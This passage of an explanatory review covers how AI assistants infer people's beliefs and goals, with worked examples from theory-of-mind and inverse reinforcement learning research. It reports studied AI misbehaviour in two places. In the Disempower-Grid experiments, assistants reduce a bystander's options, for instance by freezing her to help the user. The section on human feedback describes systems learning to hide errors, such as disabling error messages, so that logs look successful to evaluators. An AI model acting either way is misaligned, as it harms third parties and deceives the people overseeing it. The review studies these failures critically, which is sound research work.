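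$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

The reference assistant in the experiments acts at random. A positive $D_B$ means the bystander's actions have less influence with the trained assistant than with the random one.

A theorem in the paper gives a condition for the bystander to end up worse off. The trained assistant must choose actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses must outweigh anything the bystander gains in other ways. This nearly restates what a net loss is, but it attributes the harm to the assistant's choices, such as standing in a narrow corridor, rather than to the corridor itself.

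The researchers tested assistants in *Disempower-Grid*, a set of small grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. One type of assistant maximises the user's empowerment, and the other tries to help the user reach an inferred goal. According to an appendix, the second type can observe the goal, so it may have had little to infer. The table gives the share of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

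| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper concludes that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, occurring in 27% to 96% of environments. The lower figures are hard to interpret because any loss counts, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by luck would score about 50%. The layouts aren't typical, because the generator traps the user with boxes at the start and tries to keep the remaining boxes out of the bystander's way. The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant is most capable.

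The 96% figure is much clearer. The researchers suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that might get in the user's way, and freezes her to stop it. The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which everyone moves at random. Those simulations already include a bystander who wanders about, so this assistant gains less by freezing her. The comparison with the reference assistant may also make it look better than it is, since the reference assistant acts at random and presumably freezes the bystander now and then.

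Bystanders lost influence in other ways too. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user.

One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user collected less reward. Maximising the sum also allows the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment by 1 bit whenever the user gains more than 1 bit.

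Heitzig and Potham propose a stricter way to combine people's power. If $X_h$ is roughly the number of goals that person $h$ can attain, the assistant tries to keep the sum of $1/X_h$ low. If two people can each attain two goals, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the assistant reduces one of them to a single goal, her term alone is 1, and the total exceeds 1 however many goals the other person gains. So the assistant would never leave someone with only one attainable goal in order to give more goals to a person who already has at least two.

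### What would a model of the bystander contain?

Either remedy requires the assistant to know which actions the bystander has and what they lead to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. The experiments also leave out how people respond. The simulated bystander plans her path by a fixed method, so she keeps trying to reach her goal even when the assistant is sitting on it. A real person would ask the assistant to move, and how much she has lost depends partly on whether she thinks it would listen. The assistant therefore needs a second-order model of her as well as of the user.

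The assistant also needs to know what people expect of one another. In one of the paper's examples, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose her colleagues have always released rooms they didn't need and relied on others to do the same. After a month of the assistant's bookings, they may start holding on to rooms too, leaving everyone, including the manager, with fewer options. A model that treats their behaviour as fixed would not predict this. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their metric could sometimes reward an assistant for giving people false beliefs about what others will do.

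Social norms make some of this modelling easier. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a robot is driving on a road where people keep right. It predicts that most drivers will keep right because they expect others to. Collisions would reduce the drivers' power, so the robot keeps right too. It doesn't need to know where any of them is going, because it can infer from the norm both what strangers will do and what they expect from it. But a norm describes only what most people do, and some won't follow it. A British driver new to France, for example, may pull out on the left.

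## How can an assistant infer beliefs and preferences together?

If an assistant sees a British driver pull out on the left in France, it can tell what he believes about the rules of the road because it can assume he doesn't want to crash. Usually it can't assume it knows the person's goal, so it has to infer both the belief and the goal from the same behaviour.

The standard way to do this is *Bayesian theory of mind*. The assistant starts with a model of how beliefs and goals produce actions, such as the Boltzmann formula with values calculated from what the person believes. It then runs the model backwards. For each combination of a belief $b$ and a goal $g$, it calculates how likely somebody with that combination would be to take the action $a$ that she took. Bayes' rule turns the results into a probability for each combination:

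$$P(b, g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid b, g)\,P(b, g)}{\sum_{b', g'} P(a \mid b', g')\,P(b', g')}.$$

### Walking past a café

Suppose a woman who wants lunch walks past café A, which is nearby, and heads for café B. The assistant knows that A is open. It doesn't know which café she prefers or whether she thinks A is open, and it starts by giving the four combinations equal probability. If she prefers A and thinks it is open, the chance that she walks past is 0.1. In every other case the chance is 0.9.

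| Her favourite | What she thinks about A | Probability before | Chance of walking past | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| A | Closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| B | Open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| B | Closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Altogether, there is a 0.64 chance that she prefers B. In that case she is already going to the right place, and the assistant can at most check that B has a free table. If she prefers A but thinks it is closed, the assistant should tell her that it is open. If she prefers A and knows it is open, she may have been distracted or may just want a change.

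If an assistant assumed she knew A was open, it would use only the two "open" rows and become 90% sure that she prefers B. It might then book her a table there every day. If it assumed instead that she thought A was closed, it would learn nothing about her favourite from the walk.

By considering all four rows, the assistant can help without knowing which one is true. Mentioning A has about a one in three chance of getting her the lunch she wanted, so the assistant should mention it unless the harm of interrupting her is more than a third of the benefit of getting that lunch.

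An assistant that maximised effective power would instead count the goals she can attain. If she thinks A is closed, she will end up at B whichever café she wants, so she can attain one goal and has 0 bits. Telling her that A is open raises this to 1 bit, even if B is her favourite. The assistant therefore only needs the probability that she thinks A is closed, which is also 0.64. But it couldn't have calculated that probability without considering her favourite, because the chance of her walking past depends on both her belief and her favourite. Goal-agnostic assistance therefore seems to need some goal inference, at least when the assistant has to infer beliefs from behaviour.

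The answer also depends on the starting odds. People who like a café tend to know when it is open. If nine out of ten people who prefer A know its hours, the chance that she prefers A and thinks it is closed is 0.08 after the walk instead of 0.32. The assistant would then have much less reason to interrupt her.

### Beliefs that change on the way

A walk consists of many actions, and her beliefs can change between them. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for the whole sequence:

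$$P(b_{0:T}, g \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(g) \sum_{s_{0:T}} P(b_0 \mid s_0)\,P(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(b_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)\,P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g).$$

Here $b_{0:T}$ stands for her beliefs at every step, $a_{1:T}$ for her actions and $s_{0:T}$ for the states of the world. The sum covers every possible sequence of states because the observer can't see the actual one. $P(a_t \mid b_{t-1}, g)$ is the probability of each action given her goal and what she believed at the time. $P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$ describes how the world changes after each action, and $P(b_t \mid s_t)$ describes how her beliefs depend on its current state.

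The formula needs $P(b_t \mid s_t)$ because people's beliefs change with what they see along the way. If she passes A's window and sees people eating, she can no longer think A is closed. If she still walks on, the assistant should be 90% sure that she prefers B. So the assistant has to know what she could see from where she was.

As written, her belief at each step depends only on the state of the world at that step. A model of the adult with the two boxes would also need his previous belief, because his false belief was formed before he left the room. The paper can omit this because it later assumes that the person knows the true state of the world.

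If the assistant doesn't know whether A is open but assumes that she does, the arithmetic is the same as before, but 0.64 is now the probability that A is actually closed. An assistant that trusts her too much will adopt her mistaken beliefs.

To calculate the probabilities, the paper's method lists every combination of a goal and a starting state and gives each one a weight. After each action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that combination. This is simple, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a town has 20 cafés and she might think any of them open or closed, there are just over a million possible beliefs. With 20 possible favourites, there are about 21 million combinations, and each one assumes she is certain about whether every café is open.

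### Food trucks and noodle shops

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model of this kind in 2011, and extended it in 2017 with Julian Jara-Ettinger to cover what people perceive. Mao and colleagues describe the experiment that made the approach well known. It gives human participants and computer models an overhead view of a campus where somebody is walking to lunch. Food trucks can park in two spots, in opposite corners, and either spot may be empty. Shading marks the areas the walker can't see. Participants and models must infer from a single path how much he wants each truck and where he thought the trucks were.

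A person's path can reveal both what he wants and what he believes. Suppose three food trucks serve a campus, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. A student sees the Korean truck, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and comes back to eat Korean food. He must prefer Korean to Lebanese, since he turned back. He must also have hoped to find a truck he liked better than the Korean one, so his favourite must be the Mexican truck, which isn't there. An observer who assumed the student knew where every truck was would have to treat the detour as a mistake.

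The model gets this result because its simulated walker plans under uncertainty, weighing the extra steps against the chance of a better lunch. But the researcher has to supply the map, the trucks, the parking places and the area the walker can see from each point.

People can choose badly because of temptation as well as false beliefs, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models both. Its simulated people discount a reward $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how impatient they are. Such a person may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and prefers the $100. A *naive* planner doesn't foresee this change, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it.

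The program explains a person's path in terms of her beliefs, preferences, impatience, type of planning and how often she makes random mistakes. Suppose she takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a closed noodle shop. She may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. Or she may have avoided the direct route because it passes a donut shop and she knows she would give in and buy a donut.

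When 40 people were asked to explain a path like this, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation, as the program did. Temptation requires a coincidence, because she has to like the vegetarian café enough to take the detour but not enough to walk past the donuts.

In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because it attributed the donut choices to temptation, and 54% of the participants agreed. Evans and colleagues take this as support, but 27 of 50 people is close to an even split. They report a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but for 50 people it should be about 14. The result still suggests that people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour the donut shop by two to one.

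Agreement with human judges is also an odd standard for an assistant, since the judges may be wrong about the person too. Evans and colleagues list an alternative standard and more realistic settings among their priorities. Their program enumerates a grid of possible values for each unknown, so each new kind of human failing multiplies the computation, and someone has to think of that failing before the program can include it.

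### A player's mistaken physics

People can be wrong about how something works as well as about where things are. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer these mistakes from the way people use the controls of a machine. Their starting point is the value a person puts on an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

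$R$ is the reward, $V$ is the value of the next state $s'$, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. Most methods use the real physics for $T$ and infer the reward that best explains a person's actions. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with known rewards and infer the $T$ that best explains their actions. They assume that a person who keeps crashing would fly well if the world worked as she thinks it does.

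One task isn't enough to show what she thinks the keys do. If she only ever tries to land at one spot, an assistant could explain all her key presses by assuming she believes every key takes her straight there. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different targets. They sometimes also require that the outcome she expects from a key be one that some available key could really produce.

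The researchers first tested this on simulated users. One had its arrow keys mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move it down. The program learned the mix-up more accurately as it saw more tasks, and the mix-up was easier to learn when it was the same everywhere. Another user ignored inertia, and the program correctly identified that mistake. The researchers then used the first user's routes to infer its unknown preferences. A method that accounted for the learned mistake inferred them correctly, but a standard method did not. Learning the preferences and the mistake at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the mistake first.

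When the player presses a key, the assistant uses the mistake to predict where she expects to be next, then takes the real action that comes closest to getting her there. Twelve people tried this in *Lunar Lander*, the game in which Du and colleagues tested empowerment, playing 45 rounds with help and 45 without. With help, they landed more often and crashed less often, and both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement that "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance. Players seem to have noticed that the assistant was following their intentions rather than their key presses.

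It is less clear that the program had found the players' beliefs. It inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it does. This might mean that they underestimated gravity, as the researchers suggest, but people with accurate beliefs and slow reactions would crash in much the same way. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier for almost anyone. The program helped each player using a model trained on earlier players, and a model later trained on her own rounds came out the same. This is good evidence that the players shared a difficulty, but it doesn't show that the method can identify one person's particular mistake.

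This kind of help leaves the player's false belief in place and changes the controls to fit it. That works in a game with one player, but in a system that many people share, a change to suit one person's mistake would disrupt everyone else. Even in the game, her options shrink again as soon as she has to fly without the assistant.

The method needs tasks whose goals somebody already knows. Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle learn without such tasks, but that this usually proved too difficult. Their models of the physics had at most seven adjustable numbers, and they say larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations.

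They also assume that her idea of the controls stays the same, although people improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches somebody still learning to act well. They prove that some methods reliably infer her preferences under particular assumptions about how she learns, and that no method can guarantee this in other cases.

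### Adding what people say

After she walked past café A once, two explanations were equally likely, that she prefers A but thinks it is closed, or that she prefers B and knows A is open. Watching her do it every day wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same walk. The next section covers this problem in general, but here a remark could settle it. Suppose she says it's a shame about A. If half of the people who prefer A and think it is closed would say this, along with one in twenty of those who prefer B and think A is closed, and nobody who thinks A is open, then the probability that she prefers A and thinks it is closed rises to 91%.

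Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combine words and actions in this way to infer goals. Their model of the person has several steps:

- She picks a goal and plans what both she and the assistant should do to reach it.
- She acts on her half of the plan, with Boltzmann-rational choices.
- If she speaks, she mentions a few important steps from the plan.
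- A language model gives the probability that she would express those steps in the words she used.

The assistant infers goals that explain both what the person says and what she does. If she has put three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", it brings three of each. If she asks for one red key but is walking towards a gem behind two red doors, it brings two keys.

An assistant that takes part in the task it is watching might mistake its own actions for evidence of the person's plan. If it has been standing still, it might infer that she planned for it to stand still, and conclude that her goal doesn't require any help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this error by using only her actions as evidence of her plan.

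They tested the method on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems and on 25 household problems. The table shows the average probability that the assistant gave to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Guessing among the four gems would score 0.25 in the first column, and watching her was hardly better. Human raters averaged 0.67, and their judgments about her goal correlated at 0.93 with the assistant's. The researchers wrote the problems themselves and allowed only one instruction in each gem puzzle, because more would have revealed the goal. This is a fair test of inference, but a real person can often just say what she wants.

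In one puzzle, a person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, and the other leads to fewer gems. The assistant unlocks the first because it chooses the action that works best on average across the goals she might have. So an assistant that infers goals can widen a person's options simply because it isn't sure which goal she has.

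The method has no variable for the person's beliefs. If she asks for a door to be opened because she wrongly thinks there is a gem behind it, the assistant will look for some other goal that would explain the request. The assistant also never asks questions, because its way of choosing actions assigns no value to gaining information. And it checks every possible goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say will stop working when there are too many goals, plans and commands.

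### Learning to infer without labels

These methods are slow because they search through hypotheses every time somebody acts. A neural network could learn to give the answer directly, but it would normally need examples labelled with what the person was thinking. Mao and colleagues cite Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet, an early network of this kind, needed 32 million examples to match a six-month-old's ability to infer goals, and that a baby would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn that way.

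Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model without such labels. The model reads what a person has done and proposes several hypotheses about her mind, $m^{(1)}$ to $m^{(N)}$, with probabilities $q^{(1)}$ to $q^{(N)}$. A second program then scores how well the hypotheses explain her actions, and the language model receives the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)} \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m^{(i)}, s_{1:t})\,P(m^{(i)})\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)} \log q^{(i)}.$$

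The first sum is high when the hypotheses the model rates likeliest are plausible in advance and fit what she did. The second is entropy, which raises the reward when the model spreads its probability across hypotheses. In the café example, a model that puts all its probability on her preferring B and knowing A is open scores −1.49. Dividing the probability equally among the three good explanations raises the score to −0.39, and the exact Bayesian answer gets the highest possible score, −0.36. The reward therefore leads the model towards the same answer as the table, without anyone telling it what she was thinking.

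Without the entropy term, putting all the probability on one good explanation would score as well as spreading it over all three. Experiments in a simulated apartment suggest that the term matters. An assistant using the trained model helped a simulated person finish household tasks 19.1% faster than she would have alone, but only 5.2% faster when the entropy term was left out. Without $P(m)$, the gain was still 17.0%, but the model could propose a goal that includes every object in the apartment, which would explain almost any action.

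Twelve students also did four of the tasks themselves in the simulator. The table gives the average gain in speed over working alone.

| Model that inferred the goal | Simulated person | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model, untrained | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| The same model after MindZero training | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model | 17.7% | 23.4% |

The training clearly helped the small model. The paper finds no statistically significant difference between the trained model and Gemini among the students, but the errors it reports match the variation between just four tasks, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

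In a separate grid puzzle, the trained models sped up the work by 23% to 25%, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 didn't speed it up. This comparison is less fair because only the trained models were told that the person always goes to the nearest object first, which is how the simulated person was programmed.

MindZero needs much less data than ToMnet. The household training used 20 episodes with no labels for the person's goals, though the language model had already learned a great deal from text. The method relies on other assumptions instead of labels. For the household tasks, the prompt lists five kinds of task, eleven kinds of object and five places to put them, and a large language model scores the hypotheses. If that model misjudges how people with false beliefs behave, the smaller model being trained will learn the same error. Zhang and colleagues also note that their method doesn't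 yet handle people reasoning about one another, and that the input grows as the assistant keeps watching.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building machines that learn and think with people* that designers should give assistants an explicit model of a person's goals, limited resources and possibly false beliefs, rather than hope that one emerges from training for other purposes. MindZero partly does this, since its hypotheses are explicit and readable, but in the assistance tasks they contain only goals. Beliefs come up only in a separate set of two-choice questions about beliefs and goals, such as whether someone thinks a bowl is in the kitchen. The trained models answered 73% to 78% of these questions correctly. If the household assistant saw the woman walk past café A, it could conclude that she probably prefers B, but it could not represent the possibility that she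 thinks A is closed, so it would have no reason to tell her that A is open.

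## Why can behaviour fail to reveal what someone believes?

Two explanations remain possible however long an observer watches the woman walk past café A each day. A simpler case shows how either a belief or a preference can explain the same behaviour, and why that matters to an assistant.

### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

Nadia and Ruth decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella, an inconvenience of 1 unit for either of them. Nadia thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and would lose 10 units by getting wet. Ruth thinks the chance is 0.5 and would lose only 4. Without an umbrella, each expects to lose 2 units, so both carry one.

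Changing the cost doesn't separate them, because both would carry the umbrella at any cost below 2 and leave it at home at any cost above 2. Their mistakes don't separate them either. If they are Boltzmann-rational, the chance that either carries it is

$$P(\text{carry}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(pL - c)}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of rain she assumes, $L$ is her loss from getting wet and $c$ is the cost of carrying. Only the product $pL$ appears in the formula. At β = 1, both women carry the umbrella on 73% of mornings.

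Now suppose that both learn the true chance of rain, which is 0.2.

| | Nadia | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain she assumed | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from getting wet | 10 | 4 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella, before the news | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella, after the news | 2 | 0.8 |
| What she does after the news | Carries it | Leaves it |

An assistant that only had to predict their behaviour could ignore the difference until somebody told them the forecast, but an assistant that packs their bags can't. If it knows the forecast and assumes that Ruth does too, it will conclude from her habits that she would lose 10 units by getting wet, and it will pack an umbrella that she would leave at home if she knew the forecast.

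### What a bet assumes

Economists traditionally measure beliefs by offering bets. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if it rains. If Nadia thinks the chance of rain is 20% and Ruth thinks it is 50%, Nadia should pay up to 2 for the ticket and Ruth up to 5, so economists can infer the probabilities from the prices.

This works only if money is worth the same to them in wet and dry weather. Suppose Nadia needs a taxi when it rains, so an extra unit of money is worth four times as much to her then. At a price of 5, she has a 0.2 chance of gaining 5 and a 0.8 chance of losing 5. The gain counts four times as much, so the two balance. She will pay up to 5 for the ticket, as Ruth does, although she still thinks the chance of rain is 0.2.

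Economists call her utility *state-dependent*, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which she gets it. Let $p(s)$ be the probability she gives to state $s$ and $u(s,x)$ the value to her of outcome $x$ in that state. Pick any positive number $k(s)$ for each state and define

$$p'(s) = \frac{k(s)\,p(s)}{Z}, \qquad u'(s,x) = \frac{Z\,u(s,x)}{k(s)}, \qquad Z = \sum_s k(s)\,p(s).$$

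Then $p'(s)\,u'(s,x) = p(s)\,u(s,x)$ for every state and outcome. The expected value of a plan is a sum of these products, so every plan has the same expected value under both descriptions, and no choice she makes could show which one is true.

The standard theory of subjective probability, which Leonard Savage put in its definitive form, derives a person's probabilities from her choices. Karni (1996) argues in *Probabilities and Beliefs* that the theory relies on a tacit convention that utility does not depend on the state of the world. The axioms don't imply this convention, so these probabilities may not be what she believes.

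Watching her respond to ordinary evidence doesn't show which description is right. If she sees clouds, the odds of rain change by the same factor under both descriptions, and the numbers $k(s)$ cancel as before. Telling her the probability outright does help, because it replaces $p(s)$ and leaves $u(s,x)$ unchanged, which is why the forecast distinguished Nadia from Ruth.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives a person's beliefs and utilities together by requiring her actual preferences to be consistent with what she would prefer under a hypothetical set of probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of those probabilities and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and it develops an alternative that does. But an assistant that only watches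 people won't see what they would prefer under probabilities they don't believe, so it would have to ask them.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Nadia and Ruth both weigh chances against losses correctly, but real people also forget things, follow habits and have biases. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer about someone's preferences without assuming anything about how she makes decisions.

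"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" defines a *planner* as whatever turns a person's reward function into her behaviour, so the planner includes her false beliefs along with all her other failings. The paper assumes that the observer already knows her policy $\pi$, which is what she would do in every situation. The observer then has to find a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

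Every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce π anyway. Here are four ways to explain why someone carries an umbrella.

| Planner | Reward function | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
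| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |
| A sensible planner that reads every reward backwards | Her real reward function with the sign reversed | She wants to get wet and always goes about it the wrong way |

The usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. If a pair fits the behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function produces π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π. The pairs in the first three rows of the table need only a few lines of code beyond π, so they are among the simplest explanations available. The pair in the last row needs only two more minus signs than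 the true pair.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of each of her biases. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference. Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't remove the problem either.

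Part of this argument is informal. It assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's claim about the length of sensible accounts is a conjecture. The reversed reward function doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself because it leaves an assistant unable to tell what somebody wants from the exact opposite.

In one of their examples, the same action fits two opposite combinations of belief and preference. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if he has one particular pair of cards. That pair is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the pair.

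Looking inside Alice's head might settle the question. If she were a program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below one half. But to read the code this way, an observer has to know that a variable named something like "chance of winning" really stands for that, and nothing in a human brain is labelled that way.

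People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They hope, but don't prove, that a minimal set of them would be sufficient for the task, given enough data.

The umbrella example suggests that a minimal set of assumptions would solve only part of the problem. An assistant could reject all four rows of the table by assuming that people dislike getting wet and usually try to avoid what they dislike. But this wouldn't distinguish Nadia from Ruth, who are both sensible. To tell them apart, the assistant would need an assumption about their beliefs, such as that both have read the same forecast.

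### When the model is slightly wrong

No assistant will have an exact model of how somebody makes decisions, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.7 apart.

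They prove that if the model discounts future rewards at a slightly different rate than the person does, nothing can guarantee an error below 0.5. This is worrying because published estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot. The same holds if the model is slightly wrong about what she thinks will follow from her actions, as it can be when she has a false belief. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this second result to any model that derives behaviour from the values of the best available plans.

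A commuter can walk or take the bus. Compared with walking, a punctual bus is worth 100 to her and a late one −100. She thinks the bus is punctual 51% of the time, which makes it worth 2 on average, so she tends to take it. But it is actually punctual only 49% of the time, which makes it worth −2. An assistant that knows the true figure and assumes she does too will look for some reason why the bus is worth 2 to her at 49%, and might decide that she enjoys the ride. It will then book the bus for her, although she would be better off walking.

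Her belief was wrong by only two percentage points, and the assistant's advice was backwards. But she loses very little by following it, because the choice was nearly a tie. Skalse and Abate's distance measure scales an error by how much difference the choice makes, not by the gap between good and bad outcomes. Their theorems also describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, so they show that a guarantee is missing, not that typical errors are large.

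Some errors do no harm. An assistant that assumes the wrong β in the Boltzmann formula will think a person's preferences are all stronger or all weaker than they are, but it will still rank her options correctly.

Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might help. If the assistant knew that the commuter cares only about punctuality, and how much, her taking the bus would show that she thinks it is punctual more than half the time. But the true reward function may be among those ruled out, for example if she also enjoys the ride.

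Researchers have also tried to improve the model itself. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to do this. One is to add human failings by hand, as Evans and colleagues did with temptation, and the other is to learn the model from data. Adding detail by hand reduces the model's error, but the theorems apply to errors of any size. Learning the model from data runs into the planner problem again, unless somebody supplies examples in which the person's goal is already known.

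### Judging what one cannot see

People also reveal their preferences by rating things. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which companies use to train chatbots, people compare pieces of an AI system's work, and the system learns a reward function from their choices. The usual method assumes that the people comparing the work saw everything that happened.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. Their evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and gives a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each course of events $s$ that might lie behind it. If $G(s)$ is the value of $s$ to her, she prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

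$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\bar{G}(o) - \bar{G}(o'))}}, \qquad \bar{G}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

A system that takes a person's choices at face value learns to do what looks good to her, which can include hiding its errors. A natural remedy is to work out what she believed when she made those choices and interpret them accordingly.

That remedy has a limit even if the system knows her beliefs exactly, because her choices depend only on the averages $\bar{G}(o)$. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software, and the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 5. She might value both cases at 5, one at 10 and the other at 0, or even one at 1,000 and the other at −990. Each pair averages 5, so her behaviour again reveals only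 a combination of probabilities and values.

Lang and colleagues tried the remedy in four small simulations in which the program was given the evaluator's beliefs. It learned the best behaviour in three, while the usual method never did. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors because the ambiguity remained. One of the three successful simulations had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

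They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate measure error differently, which is why their result seems to contradict this one. The commuter's assistant misjudged the average value of the bus by only 4 units, against stakes of 100, but that was enough to reverse its advice. The bound also weakens as the situation approaches ambiguity.

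When would a model of the evaluator's beliefs remove the ambiguity altogether? Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, answer this for an evaluator who thinks in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid, and who values a course of events by adding up the values of its features. Let $\lambda(s)$ list how strongly each feature is really present in $s$, and let $\epsilon(o)$ list how strongly she believes it is present when she sees $o$. The ambiguity disappears if there are weights $Z$ such that, for every $s$,

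$$\lambda(s) = \sum_o Z_{so}\,\epsilon(o).$$

Combining her ratings with the same weights then gives the true value of $s$. So her beliefs can be wrong about some of what she sees, as long as they cover enough different combinations of features.

In one of their examples, a reviewer rating blocks of code misses a security flaw in one block and gives it a 3. Suppose her other ratings show that validity alone is worth 3 to her. A system that assumes she noticed the flaw will conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws. A system that knows she missed it will avoid that mistake, but it still can't learn from this rating how much she minds them.

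The system can find the answer by showing her another valid block with a flaw that she does notice. If she rates that block at −2, the flaw is worth −5 to her, and the system can apply that value to the flaw she missed. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the extra example. In another case, a system is learning a child's taste in stories. If it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it needs ratings for three stories instead of four.

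All this requires knowing which features the evaluator uses and what she believes about each observation. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact one allows, though it may leave more ambiguity. They propose building a richer model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal.

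### Three ways to reduce the ambiguity

These methods tend to infer either what someone believes or what they want by assuming the other is already known. Lang and Forré need to know the evaluator's beliefs to infer her values. Reddy and colleagues, who studied players' mistaken ideas about a game's controls, needed to know the players' goals to infer their beliefs.

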